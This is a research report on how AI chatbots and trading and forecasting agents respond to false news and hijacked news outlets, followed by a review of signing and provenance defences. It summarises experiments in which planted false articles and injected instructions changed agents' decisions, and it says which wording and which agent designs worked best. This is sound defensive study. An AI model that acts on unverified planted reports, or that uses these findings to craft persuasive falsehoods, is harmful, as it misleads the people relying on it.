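The newest results are better. In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 falsehoods that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Half of the questions were neutral and half assumed that the falsehood was true. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it began correctly, analysed the claim or its sources accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both, though Google's debunked most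 of the falsehoods and Bing's failed on most.

Some answers showed the judgement a news-reading agent needs, and others lacked it. Asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than from audited data. Meta AI, however, credited the French magazine Le Point with a report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. Le Point had never published it. Pro-Russian websites had spread the claim in a video that imitated the magazine, and Meta AI repeated the false attribution. Six paragraphs down, it added that it could find no official confirmation.

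Corrections do not always fix the problem. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found in August that several models repeated false claims about wars and other subjects before and after it wrote about those claims. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools give wrong answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

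These audits count misquotations, wrong attributions, out-of-date facts, and falsehoods from weak or fake sources. None of them measures the risk from hijacked outlets. For most of NPR's and NewsGuard's questions, good reporting that contradicted the falsehood already existed, and the chatbot had to find and believe it. In the first few minutes after a hijacking, the best-known source carries the false story and there may be no denial yet, so a chatbot that scored perfectly on NewsGuard's test could still repeat PAP's mobilisation story at 2.05 pm.

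### What a preference for reputable outlets costs

The audits give good reason to steer agents towards reputable outlets, since the Pravda network could easily mislead an agent that treated every page equally. Developers and search companies have evidently had some success at this. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined more than 366,000 citations in answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google systems. About 9 per cent were to news sources, and few of those were to low-credibility outlets.

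The same study found that the news citations were concentrated on a small number of outlets. This makes junk sites less useful to propagandists, but someone who steals a password at one of the favoured outlets could reach a great many agents with a single story, and the agents would be inclined to believe it. The more strongly agents prefer reputable sources, the more useful a hijacked one is to an attacker. None of the experiments on source preference used a hijacked outlet, so the size of this effect is unknown.

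Schuster and colleagues' remedy for repetition illustrates the trade-off. A model trained to stick with a government source, however many times social media users repeat the contrary, would resist a flood of copied propaganda. But on the night of the false nuclear alert in Russia, the official app and channels carried the falsehood. If ordinary people had been posting that nothing was happening outside, an agent with that training would have been slower to take them seriously. An untrained agent might have come to believe them, but for the poor reason that it had read the same thing several times.

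Dropping the preference would still be a mistake. A hijacked agency carries a false story for minutes or hours, whereas junk sites publish falsehoods constantly, so an agent that prefers PAP to an unknown website will be right far more often than one that doesn't. But its rare mistakes will tend to be on the subjects where they do the most harm, because attackers who get into a news agency use the access for important stories. A domain filter doesn't account for this. Once a developer has approved pap.pl, the filter treats football results and an order calling up 200,000 people the same way.

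## How easily does false news change what an AI agent does?

In most of the experiments on source preference, a model picked an article or a fact, and its choice had no further effect. Other researchers have given false news to agents that trade shares or forecast events, and counted how often the decision changed. The rates range from about 20 per cent to nearly 100, partly because the researchers counted different things and partly because some false reports work far better than others. None of these experiments used a hijacked outlet, so applying the results to hijackings is an inference.

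### One false report and a trading agent

Wang and Saxena ran the trading agent described earlier on 15 American stocks, including Apple, Tesla and ExxonMobil, and recorded about 10,000 decisions. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. In the main test, they added one false item at a time to the day's news. Each item was a report of a specific event at the company, a claim that investors' mood had changed, a selection of a few indicators that left out the rest, an imitation of a panel of technical readings, or a set of sources presented as agreeing. For comparison, they also planted instructions that told the agent to drop its trading rules.

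False news changed the agent's decision in 62 per cent of 3,750 runs, and planted instructions changed it in 14 per cent of 3,000. A quarter of the instructions tried to make the agent misuse tools, which it doesn't have, and leaving those out raises the figure only to 16 per cent. Chance doesn't explain the gap either, because the decision never changed in 150 runs with the same small amount of randomness and no false item. When an attack worked, the agent switched action about 19 times in 20, for example from holding to selling, and otherwise changed only the number of shares.

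Reports of a specific event changed the most decisions, at 79 per cent, and vague claims about mood changed the fewest, at 51 per cent. Two short reports of trouble involving a company's executives changed the decision for every stock in every run, but the sample was only 15 stocks, and the margin of error allows a true rate as low as 78 per cent. In a separate test of 22 kinds of event, a rumour about export controls changed 87 per cent of decisions, and a gloomy story about a company's general prospects changed 22 per cent. In 87 per cent of the successful runs, the agent traded in the direction the false report implied, so an attacker who changed a decision could usually choose the direction of the trade. The 22 kinds of event did not include missile strikes, mobilisations or other acts of war, which hijackers in wartime tend to announce.

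The wording mattered as well as the claim. The researchers took one of the reports that always worked and removed either its reference to a source or its urgent wording, without changing the claim. The success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero. The test covered only one claim about one stock, with five runs for each wording. If the result holds more widely, a hijacked news agency is a greater risk to its readers, because a story on its wire has a named source by default. PAP's intruder also marked the mobilisation story "urgent".

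For three stocks, Wang and Saxena added between 12 and 240 other headlines to the feed, and the agent still followed the false report in all 60 runs. But these came from a pool of a dozen general market headlines, repeated as needed, and none dealt with the false claim. A real feed of that size would probably include reports from journalists who had contacted the company. Wang and Saxena left tests with genuine reports that contradict the false one for later work.

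The agent checked only whether the news was about the right company. A false report about one company changed trades in another just 7 per cent of the time.

The agent's existing plans also made a large difference. The fake panel of technical readings changed the decision 91 per cent of the time when the agent was going to do nothing, and 12 per cent of the time when it was going to buy. Across the 15 stocks, the average success rate ranged from 34 per cent for Microsoft to 87 per cent for Amazon. The 62 per cent figure therefore averages very different situations, and the same false report could fail one day and work the next.

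### What made the trading agent harder to mislead

Setting the agent to trade conservatively cut the average success rate of false reports from 55 per cent to 28. The setting gave complete protection for the three stocks that the agent had planned to leave alone, but none for the two that it had planned to buy, where false reports still changed 70 per cent of decisions. A cautious agent mostly does nothing, so false news is unlikely to make it start a trade but can still stop it from making one.

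Using a larger model reduced the effect of some kinds of false news. On five of the most effective items, GPT-4o changed its decision 44 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. It stopped following the fake technical panels and the claims that several sources agreed. Wang and Saxena attribute this to the real market data it was given. False reports of company events still worked 93 per cent of the time. The agent had no data that could contradict a report about an executive, however capable the model was.

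GPT-5, a reasoning model, did no better overall, at 45 per cent. The false reports about executives did not change its decisions on two stocks in which it had no position. On the other three, where it already had a position, they changed its decision in 33 to 100 per cent of runs. It also followed the fake technical panels 60 per cent of the time, which GPT-4o had never done.

All these tests probably understate the problem, because the researchers put each false item under a label that marked it as adversarial, which no hijacker would do. They then removed the label and ran the false item as the first ordinary headline, using three stocks and the 12 events that had worked best on the original agent. Four models from three companies changed their decisions in 46 to 72 per cent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from zero with the label to 46 per cent without it. The item's position changed along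 with the label, so either could be responsible.

The best protection came from splitting the work among several agents, but only in certain arrangements. Wang and Saxena compared three, using eight stocks and one false item of each type:

- In a hierarchy, three analysts (covering the company's finances, its price chart and the market's mood) reported to a fourth agent, which wrote a summary for the trader. False news changed 9 per cent of decisions.
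- In a chain, a news analyst passed its findings to a risk evaluator, which passed its own to the trader. The rate was 28.5 per cent.
- In a debate, three analysts exchanged views for two rounds and the trader read the whole record. The rate was 74.5 per cent, about the same as for a single agent working alone.

The false story appeared in at least one analyst's output in every run, even with the hierarchy. In the hierarchy, the trader received a hedged summary and did not act on it. In the debate, the analysts' exchanges made one false report look like a consensus, and the trader acted on it.

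The hierarchy's 9 per cent is only partly reassuring, because all its analysts read the same news feed and none had checked the false report against an independent source. On ordinary days it made the same eight decisions as the single agent, so it wasn't simply refusing to trade. But the researchers did not give it a true report of a dramatic event. A trader that acts on a hedged summary might be just as slow to respond when an executive really has been arrested.

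### Do other studies of trading agents agree?

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found a much lower rate. They built a team of GPT-4.1 agents (analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager) and had it trade Bitcoin and four technology stocks over the first 61 trading days of 2026. Their attacker could plant text on the web and wanted the team either to buy or to sell. They replaced one news article in ten with a false one and counted only the days when the team would not otherwise have made the trade the attacker wanted. The false news led the team to make that trade on 22 per cent of those days when the attacker wanted it to sell, and on 19 per cent when the attacker wanted it to buy.

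The results differ partly because Wang and Saxena counted any change, whereas Na and colleagues counted only changes to the chosen trade. Na and colleagues also hid instructions in social media posts, and these worked on 24 to 30 per cent of days, at least as often as the false news. Instructions did far worse in Wang and Saxena's study. One possible reason is that Na and colleagues' instructions reached an analyst whose job was to summarise posts, while Wang and Saxena aimed theirs at an agent with firm trading rules. The finding that false facts beat planted instructions by four to one may be particular to Wang and Saxena's agent.

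Na and colleagues concluded that no arrangement of agents is safe in itself. In one design, three analysts voted and the majority won. When the attacker used false news to push for selling, the attack succeeded on 0.7 per cent of days, because the other two analysts outvoted the misled one. When the attacker pushed for buying, it succeeded on 44 per cent. On many of those days another analyst already favoured buying, so one misled vote was enough for a majority. In a real hijacking, a false report that fits other signals would presumably also need to persuade very few readers.

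Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, studied the volume of false posts instead. They added invented social media posts to the material read by a team of agents that traded Apple shares for one month in 2021. Posts of random mood had little effect, as did uniformly negative posts when they made up 15 per cent of what the team's social media analyst read. From 30 per cent upwards, negative posts cut the month's return by 3 to 4 percentage points. A single agent's return fell by 5 to 6 points. The loss almost disappeared when one coordinator had to argue only the positive case and another only the negative one, before a third combined them. This does not contradict Wang and Saxena's result on debate, because their debaters could persuade one another, while the prompts here kept the two cases opposed until the end. One stock in one month is thin evidence for either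 design.

Some of the attackers in this literature have much more control than a hijacker would. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) refined its false news using feedback from the agent under attack, and could also adjust the agent's instructions, for example to make it overconfident. On 60 days of Bitcoin data from 2023, the full attack changed 26.7 per cent of the agent's decisions, compared with 23.3 per cent without the adjusted instructions. Giving the agent a summary of recent price history reduced the full attack's rate to 18.3 per cent. With one decision a day, that is a fall from 16 changed decisions to 11, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Price history could help against a false story about the market, but would be much less use against one about a troop movement.

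*TradeTrap* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced all the news and social media text about selected stocks with coordinated false stories and left the prices alone. An agent that could adapt its strategy beat the market benchmark on genuine news, but its returns fell back towards the benchmark on the false stories. The false stories also drove the decisions of an agent with a fixed procedure, and only the limits built into that procedure kept its returns steady. Few hijackers could replace everything an agent reads, although attackers did reach several Ukrainian outlets on one evening in 2024.

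*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes a different trick tested by Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov. They altered one day's headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text, so that software read something different from what a person saw. The simulated system's annual return fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.70 in the worst case. A hijacker doesn't need such tricks, but the result shows how much one day of manipulated news can reduce a year's return.

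Changing a decision did not reliably cost the victim money, however. In Liu and colleagues' study, three rival methods of attack left the agent with higher returns than it earned on clean news. In Na and colleagues' study, the typical successful attack made no difference to the final value of the portfolio. Wang and Saxena ran a campaign of false good news every day for two months, and the victims ended up better off because the market happened to rise. Each false report still made the agent trade about $16,000 of the $20,000 it could spend, in the direction the attacker chose.

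### Forecasters that read false news

Forecasting agents are closer to the wartime case than trading agents are, because people ask them about ceasefires, elections and invasions. They gather news much as other agents do, but produce a probability instead of a trade.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested this on 500 questions whose answers were already known, with an archive of 17.4 million news articles. Their attacker could only publish articles. One AI-written article moved 56 per cent of the targeted forecasts across the 50 per cent mark, and ten articles moved 89 per cent. Some forecasts would have moved anyway. Running one of the forecasters again changed 12 per cent of its forecasts, and adding five neutral articles changed considerably more.

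These forecasters used small open models and were inaccurate even on clean news. The best of them did worse than it would have by answering 15 per cent to every question, which was the share of questions that turned out to be "yes". It gave Nice a 25 per cent chance of winning the French football league when betting odds implied 1 per cent, and five false articles raised its estimate to 85 per cent. The study therefore shows how easily false news changes the forecasts of weak forecasters, and its results may not apply to good ones.

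Lu and Zhang labelled the same false articles as coming from major wire services, from obscure websites, or from the outlets that appeared most often in the archive. The forecasts shifted by an average of about 21 percentage points in all three cases. An attacker would therefore have shifted these forecasts about as much by publishing on an obscure website as by hijacking a wire service such as Reuters.

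This seems to contradict the evidence that models favour well-known outlets, and Wang and Saxena's result on named sources. The methods may explain the difference. Lu and Zhang's system condensed each article into bullet points before forecasting, which may have removed the publisher's name, whereas Wang and Saxena's agent read a sentence that included the source. Neither team tested the other's set-up.

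Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, repeated the test on much newer models: GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.20 and GLM-5.3 Flash. They asked 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets, on sport, politics and the economy, and wrote a false article for each. In one test they placed the article at the top of what the model read. Among forecasts that had originally contradicted the article, it reversed 82 per cent of those about shares and 74 per cent of those from prediction markets. The rate was highest for political questions, at 88 per cent, and lowest for sport, at 51 per cent. When the models were run a second time without any false article, 17 per cent of the share forecasts reversed.

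A high reversal rate does not by itself show bad judgement, because a forecaster ought to change its answer when a true article makes an equally decisive claim. Zhang and Stadie compared their false articles with genuine ones, which changed about a third as many decisions. But only the false articles were written to settle the question, so the difference reflects how relevant the claims were more than whether they were true.

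More worryingly, the models had trouble telling false news from genuine news. When the researchers showed them one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, the models flagged 98 per cent of the false articles but also 46 per cent of the genuine ones. The events were too recent for the models' training to help. The models rarely raised the question unprompted, and their written reasoning doubted the false event in only about one forecast in twenty.

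The owner of such a forecaster would not notice much from its results either. On the share questions, its accuracy was 48 per cent before the attack and 52 per cent after it, a difference within the margin of error. Accuracy rose from 46 to 86 per cent when the false article happened to point the right way, and fell from 50 to 15 per cent when it pointed the wrong way. The attacker guessed right about half the time, so average accuracy barely changed even though the forecaster was now mostly repeating the attacker's guess.

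The defences that Zhang and Stadie tried had drawbacks. Removing every passage that a model judged to be fabricated cut the reversal rate from 74 to 23 per cent, but it also removed 47 per cent of genuine new articles. Splitting the archive into eight parts, making a forecast from each and taking the middle value cut the rate from 82 to 14 per cent, since one article could affect only one forecast. That works only for somebody who owns the archive, not for an agent that searches the web. Each defence on its own failed against a slightly different attack. Combining them gave longer-lasting protection but changed 29 per cent of decisions on days without an attack.

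The percentages in the table are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different measures and different kinds of access.

| Study | How the false text got in | System | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One item added to the day's news | One agent, 15 stocks | 62% of decisions changed |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Altered headlines on one day | Price forecast plus a model that scores headlines | Annual return down 3.67 points on average |
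| *TradeTrap* | All text about chosen stocks replaced | One adaptive agent, one with a fixed procedure | Adaptive agent fell back towards the benchmark |
| Liu and colleagues | Altered news, adjusted instructions | One agent, Bitcoin, 60 days | 26.7% of decisions changed |
| Na and colleagues | One article in ten replaced | Team of agents, five assets | 19 to 22% moved to the attacker's choice |
| Sua and colleagues | Negative posts, 15 to 75% of those read | Team of agents, Apple, one month | Return down 3 to 4 points from 30% upwards |
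| Lu and Zhang | One article in a large archive | Small-model forecasters, 500 questions | 56% of targeted forecasts changed sides |
| Zhang and Stadie | One article at the top of the reading | Newer models, 491 questions | 74 to 82% of opposing forecasts reversed |

### Would a hijacked outlet do more damage?

Wang and Saxena describe their results as a lower bound for hijacked outlets. This is probably right as a comparison between two attackers, because the same false report should change the same agent's decision at least as often when it comes from Reuters as when it comes from an unknown account. Even if the publisher's name makes no difference, as Lu and Zhang found, the two versions would change the decision equally often.

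A false report under a famous name could be easier to catch than a rumour from an unknown account, because other outlets should carry a real story from a famous source within minutes. If only the Associated Press reports explosions at the White House, the lack of other coverage is suspicious. Some trading programs avoided the 2013 crash by noticing that no other outlet had the story. The AI agents in these experiments seldom used this clue. One of Zhang and Stadie's systems, modelled on the AIA Forecaster from the investment firm Bridgewater, has a supervising agent that reviews the others' forecasts. In 29 per cent of attacked runs, the supervisor noted that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. However, it could overrule the other agents only when it was highly confident, which it rarely was.

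Real agents could act on real hijackings less often than the 62 per cent figure suggests. Wang and Saxena wrote their false reports to move a share price, and the vaguer ones often failed. Hijackers write for other purposes and sometimes badly, as the misspelled headline on the Czech agency's site showed. Wang and Saxena also gave the agent every false report directly, whereas an agent that made one decision a day would most likely have missed the mobilisation story while it was on PAP's site.

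How often an agent reads the false story may matter more than how it reacts. Zhang and Stadie hid their false article in archives, and simple systems that searched them found it in only 2 to 15 per cent of runs. Their versions of two leading forecasting systems, the AIA Forecaster and one from xAI, run many searches at once and found it in about 90 per cent. On political questions, these two systems then reversed 63 and 74 per cent of the forecasts that had opposed the article. But the archives held only a few thousand passages, so the article was far easier to find than it would be on the open web. A story on a major agency's wire might be nearly as easy to find, because other sites copy it and search engines rank the agency highly.

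Zhang and Stadie's results seem to weaken the objection that the reference agent used a small model, because the newer models they tested followed false articles at least as readily as GPT-4o-mini had followed false headlines. But these were mostly the fast, cheap versions of their makers' models, and neither team tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Such a model might do considerably better if it had time to search and a reason to be suspicious. GPT-5 refused to act on the false reports for two of its five stocks, which is weak evidence for this.

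The lack of contradicting reports is a more serious gap, because in most of the hijackings a denial came within the hour. In the nearest available test, Zhang and Stadie gave models two false articles that argued opposite ways. The share of forecasts that followed the attacker's article fell from 86 per cent to 44, but the models did not become more cautious. Most of their 614 explanations mentioned the conflict, yet none hedged about the direction. A model may well give more weight to a government's denial than to a rival story. None of these experiments paired a false report with the outlet's own retraction, which an agent would probably have found if it had checked PAP's service an hour after the first copy went out.

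## What can signatures and provenance records prove?

The models that Zhang and Stadie tested could not reliably tell false articles from genuine ones, so an agent needs evidence from outside the text. Signatures and provenance records can supply some by showing that a message came from a particular organisation's systems, but the false mobilisation story on PAP's wire also came from PAP's systems.

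### How an outlet signs a message

An outlet that signs its messages has a pair of matching *keys*, which are very long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, explains the method for emergency alerts in *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026). It would work the same way for a news story:

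1. The outlet's software runs the text through a *hash function*, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing "200,000" to "20,000" would produce a completely different fingerprint.
2. The software combines the fingerprint with the private key to make the signature, and attaches it to the story.
3. The reader's software works out the fingerprint again from the text it received.
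4. It uses the public key to check that the signature matches this fingerprint.

In symbols, with m for the message, H for the hash function and s for the signature:

s = Sign(private key, H(m))

Verify(public key, H(m), s) = valid or invalid

Without the private key, nobody can feasibly make a signature that passes the check. The reader also needs to know that the public key belongs to the outlet, so a company called a certificate authority checks the outlet's identity and issues a *certificate* linking the key to the outlet. If someone steals the private key, the authority can *revoke* the certificate, declaring it no longer valid.

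A valid signature shows that someone able to use the outlet's private key signed exactly this text. An intruder can do this without copying the key, by reaching a program that signs whatever it receives. The signature is therefore good evidence that the outlet carried the text, but it is evidence that an editor approved it only if the outlet never signs anything without an editor's approval.

### What the existing signatures cover

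When an agent opens an "https" address, the website presents a certificate for its domain and proves that it holds the matching private key. The connection then protects the page from changes in transit. This shows that a page came from ceskenoviny.cz, for example, but the false assassination story came from there too. It doesn't expose a cloned site unless somebody checks the domain, because a forger can get a valid certificate for a name that is one letter different. The proof ends with the connection, so text that the agent saves and passes on has no proof attached that another program could check.

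Email has a similar system, DKIM, in which the sender's mail server signs each message for its domain. The signature lets a recipient confirm that an email left PAP's mail system, but emails an intruder sends from an employee's mailbox carry the same signature. A newer standard, HTTP Message Signatures, lets websites and their visitors sign individual web messages. News sites could use it to sign articles, but its best-known use so far is by AI agents, which sign their requests so websites can recognise them.

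*Content Credentials* are signed records for photos, videos and other files. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the BBC, writes the standard. A record can show which camera or AI tool made a file and how people have edited it since. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) that the tool signs the main record and the publisher signs a separate statement of its identity. The IPTC also keeps a list of publishers whose identity it has checked, but *Media Provenance* explains that being on the list is not evidence that a publisher's content is true.

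*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites joint guidance in which security agencies acknowledge that Content Credentials cannot prevent legitimate signers from signing misleading statements. Software that checks signatures treats a hijacked outlet as a legitimate signer.

The C2PA standard also has weaknesses. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 and tested the tools that check credentials. They describe how Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-made image with the camera's own key. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. C2PA makes the check for revoked certificates optional because asking an authority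 about a certificate can reveal what somebody is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloading a complete list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the standard forbids this.

They also replaced the timestamp on a signed image without any tool detecting the change. Both flaws matter after a hijacking, because an outlet whose private key was stolen would want readers to reject everything signed after the theft but keep trusting what it had signed before. That requires working revocation and reliable dates. The IPTC says that recent versions have fixed problems found in early ones, for example by requiring secure timestamps. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker could swap the timestamp, and that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. They advise against relying on the system for journalism yet.

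Public alerts can carry signatures too. Many warning systems use the *Common Alerting Protocol* (CAP), a shared format that lets one message set off phones, sirens and broadcasts. The standard, OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), makes signatures optional and forbids receiving software from rejecting a signed alert merely because it cannot check the signature, since the priority is to get the warning out.

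In the United States, more than 2,000 authorities send alerts through a federal gateway, IPAWS, which requires their signature and adds its own. Radio and television stations must reject an alert in the CAP format if its signature is invalid, but they may broadcast one with no signature, so a forger can leave the signature off. In June 2026 the FCC proposed to close this gap. The change seems unlikely to block many real warnings, since only 23 of the 20,682 participants in a nationwide test in 2023 reported problems with the signature.

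Stations also relay alerts to one another in an older format that turns the data into sound. Advisers to the FCC calculated that a signature would add 8.6 seconds to processing each of these alerts, and each station in the relay might add further delay. The stations would also need internet access to renew certificates, which typically expire after a year, and a disaster or war could cut off that access.

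### Who signs news in 2026, and who checks

Most of the hijackings described earlier put out text, but publishers mainly sign pictures and video. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, reported in January that secure provenance records worked only for limited kinds of text, such as Office documents and PDFs. By July, according to the IPTC, the standard also covered plain text and web pages. However, the public uses the IPTC listed that month included no news agency signing its written dispatches, so a subscriber to PAP's wire probably still couldn't check its stories this way.

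The IPTC's best example from broadcasting is France Télévisions, which signs the video file of its daily news programme. The BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the German broadcaster WDR and the news agency AFP take part in the verified publishers programme, according to IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme*, but they don't necessarily sign everything. The Canadian and European public broadcasters have shown a complete chain, from a signing camera through editing to a player that checks the result. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* describes this as a working system that much of the industry has yet to match.

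In June 2025 camera makers were still waiting for news publishers to commit to C2PA credentials first, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). A year later Canon, Sony, Nikon and Leica all sold cameras that could sign photos, and Google had added signing to its Pixel phones. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach credentials to the images their AI tools make. TikTok uses credentials to label AI-made uploads, and it joined the C2PA steering committee in July 2026. These systems mostly help people recognise AI-made pictures, so they are of little help with a false sentence on a real agency's site.

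Cost is an obstacle for small outlets. The IPTC estimates that a publisher's identity certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and says that most of the expense comes from integrating signing into the newsroom's systems. A local paper could buy an inexpensive service that automatically signs everything it publishes, but the service would also sign any story an intruder published.

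The publishers' list also raises the worry that governments could misuse signing. A government could require a licence to sign, or press a certificate authority to revoke an exiled newspaper's certificate. Using several certificate authorities in different countries would help, and the IPTC endorses four. If a government took over an outlet, the new management would normally get its private key.

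AI agents rarely seem to read any of these records. Anthropic's search tool gives its models results that have no field for a signature. An agent that received only the text around an image would not see the image's credentials. In May 2026 the watermarking company Digimarc launched a service that lets agents check and create provenance records, according to Help Net Security's *Digimarc adds provenance, audit, and verification controls for AI agent workflows*. Ken Sickles, a Digimarc executive, says in TechIntelPro's *Digimarc introduces provenance infrastructure for AI agents* that most organisations using agents cannot reliably verify what those agents read. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim fits how the search tools work.

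### What a missing signature means

An attacker who cannot forge a signature can leave it out. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that checkers could deter this only by treating unsigned material as suspect, which would mean applying provenance tools to everything, authentic or not. The IPTC hopes that a missing record will eventually serve as a warning.

Distrusting files that lack credentials could discredit true reports in a war. People filming a strike on their street probably have no signing camera and may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Platforms also remove provenance records from genuine files. LinkedIn, for example, displays a badge on signed pictures but strips the record from the copy users can download. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) takes the more careful view that missing credentials leave a file's origin unresolved.

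How much a missing signature should count depends on who supposedly sent the item and how it arrived. An agent could multiply its odds that the item is genuine by:

P(no signature, if genuine) ÷ P(no signature, if fake)

Suppose a broadcaster signs every bulletin, 1 in 100 genuine copies loses its signature on the way, and 99 in 100 fakes have none (these numbers are invented). Genuine copies are then about 0.01 times as likely as fakes to be unsigned, so an unsigned bulletin is very suspicious. On a platform that strips all signatures, that ratio is 1, and a missing signature is no evidence of a fake. The ratio is also close to 1 for witnesses' phone videos, since hardly any are signed in the first place. A rule that distrusted everything unsigned would treat all three cases alike.

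An anonymous witness can still get some of the benefit of a signature if a news organisation checks their identity privately and adds its own signature to the video. The consultant Paul Reinitz, quoted by the IPTC, recommends this and says that nobody can have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity. The news organisation's own security matters more under this arrangement, because its signature may be the only one on the video.

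### Which attacks each check would catch

The table compares four attacks: impersonation, such as the fake Euronews clips; a signal overridden in transit, as Iran's state broadcaster reported in June 2025; a stolen journalist's account, as at PAP; and an abused operator console, as with Ukraine's Air Alert. It also includes four measures that could help with stolen accounts and abused consoles. An outlet could keep its signing key outside the publishing system, require two people to approve drastic messages, enter every signed item in a public log, and issue retractions that software can read. The label "Catches" assumes that the receiver checks for a signature and refuses items that should have one but don't.

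| Check | Impersonation | Overridden signal | Stolen account | Abused console | In use for news? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted web connection | Catches a cloned site if somebody checks the domain | No use | Misses | Misses | Yes, almost everywhere |
| Email signature | Catches a forged sender's domain | No use | Misses | Misses | Yes |
| Content Credentials, added automatically | Catches | Would catch, if receivers checked live signals | Misses | Misses | A few publishers, mostly pictures and video |
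| Signed public alert | Catches | Catches | Misses | Misses | No, only for alerts |
| Key outside the publishing system | Catches | Catches | Catches, unless the intruder deceives the approver | Catches, with the same exception | Not known |
| Two approvals | Adds nothing | Adds nothing | Catches if the intruder controls one person's login | Catches, with the same condition | Not known; some alert agencies use it |
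| Public log | Catches, because there is no entry | Catches | Speeds up discovery | Speeds up discovery | Proposed only |
| Machine-readable retraction | Little help | Little help | Corrects afterwards | Corrects afterwards | Partly, on agency wires |

Signatures work against impersonation and overridden signals because the attacker in these cases doesn't get the outlet's private key. The IPTC reports that specifications for signing live television streams exist but that no broadcaster uses them in regular production. An ordinary satellite receiver would not check the signatures either.

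An attacker with a stolen account or console may be able to publish false messages with valid signatures. The IPTC advises publishers to remove all existing provenance records from a file when they publish it and then add their own, with a statement that they stand by the content. This protects sources, whose names or locations may be in the older records. But if software does this automatically, it also adds the outlet's signed statement to anything an intruder publishes through a stolen account. The American alert system has the same weakness. Juvare's *IPAWS Messaging Administrator Guide Overview*, a manual for alerting software, indicates that FEMA, the federal emergency agency, issues a certificate to the local agency and leaves individual accounts to that agency's own software. Anyone who takes over an operator's session can probably send a correctly signed alert.

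A false story with a valid signature could do more harm than an unsigned one. Kaptur reports that in a study of news consumers in three countries, provenance information on news images increased trust in both the image and its source.

### Keys outside the publishing system

PAP's intruder had an employee's passwords. If the agency had kept its signing key off the publishing system, on a separate device that displayed each story and signed it only after an editor approved it, the intruder could still have put the mobilisation story on the wire. But the story would have been unsigned, and subscribers' software could have held it back.

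The signing device has to display the text itself, because if the editor reads the story on an infected computer, malware can show one text and send another to be signed. Young and colleagues recommend protecting cameras' keys from theft by keeping them in a *secure enclave*, a protected part of the chip. But even a key that nobody can copy will sign a fake if the surrounding equipment passes it one, as happened with the Nikon camera.

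ČTK's experience is some evidence that keeping the client wire separate from the website works, since the hack of the website did not affect the wire. If the wire desk had signed each dispatch, and the website and app had rejected anything without that signature, the assassination story could not have appeared on either.

The parts for such a system exist, and companies already sell signing devices for other purposes, but no news agency is known to work this way. Agencies have reason to hesitate, because they compete to be first and each approval takes time. As a compromise, an agency could sign sports results automatically and require an editor's device for reports of war, mobilisation or the death of a leader. Somebody would then have to sort the stories, and an intruder could try to get a false report of war signed automatically by labelling it as sports.

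### Two people for drastic messages

The best-known case for requiring two approvals is an employee's mistake. On 13 January 2018 a warning officer at Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent the public a ballistic missile alert. Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* quotes the finding that the agency had not required a second officer to confirm such alerts. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system, according to FCC testimony. Afterwards it began requiring two people for tests and real alerts, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, and prepared templates for corrections.

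Against an intruder, the rule is only as strong as the place that enforces it. If the second approval is a button on the same panel, somebody who controls the server can skip it. The hackers who claimed the attack on Russia's emergency app said that they had got in through its API, which might have bypassed a rule built into the operators' web page. A stronger design would give each officer a separate key and make the phones and sirens count the signatures:

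accept the alert only if at least 2 of the n officers' signatures are valid

Breaking into the server would then not be enough, because an intruder would need two officers' devices. American receivers couldn't apply this test today, because a local agency has one certificate for all its staff, and stations check the federal gateway's signature.

To avoid delaying missile warnings, officials could require two signatures only for rarer alerts, such as those for radiation or street fighting, and let one officer sound an ordinary air-raid alarm. If the hackers in Ukraine had only one operator's access, this rule would have stopped some of their false alerts, but not the missile alerts sent with them. It would also push a careful attacker towards ordinary missile alerts. An all-clear might also need two signatures, since ending an alarm late is less dangerous than starting one late.

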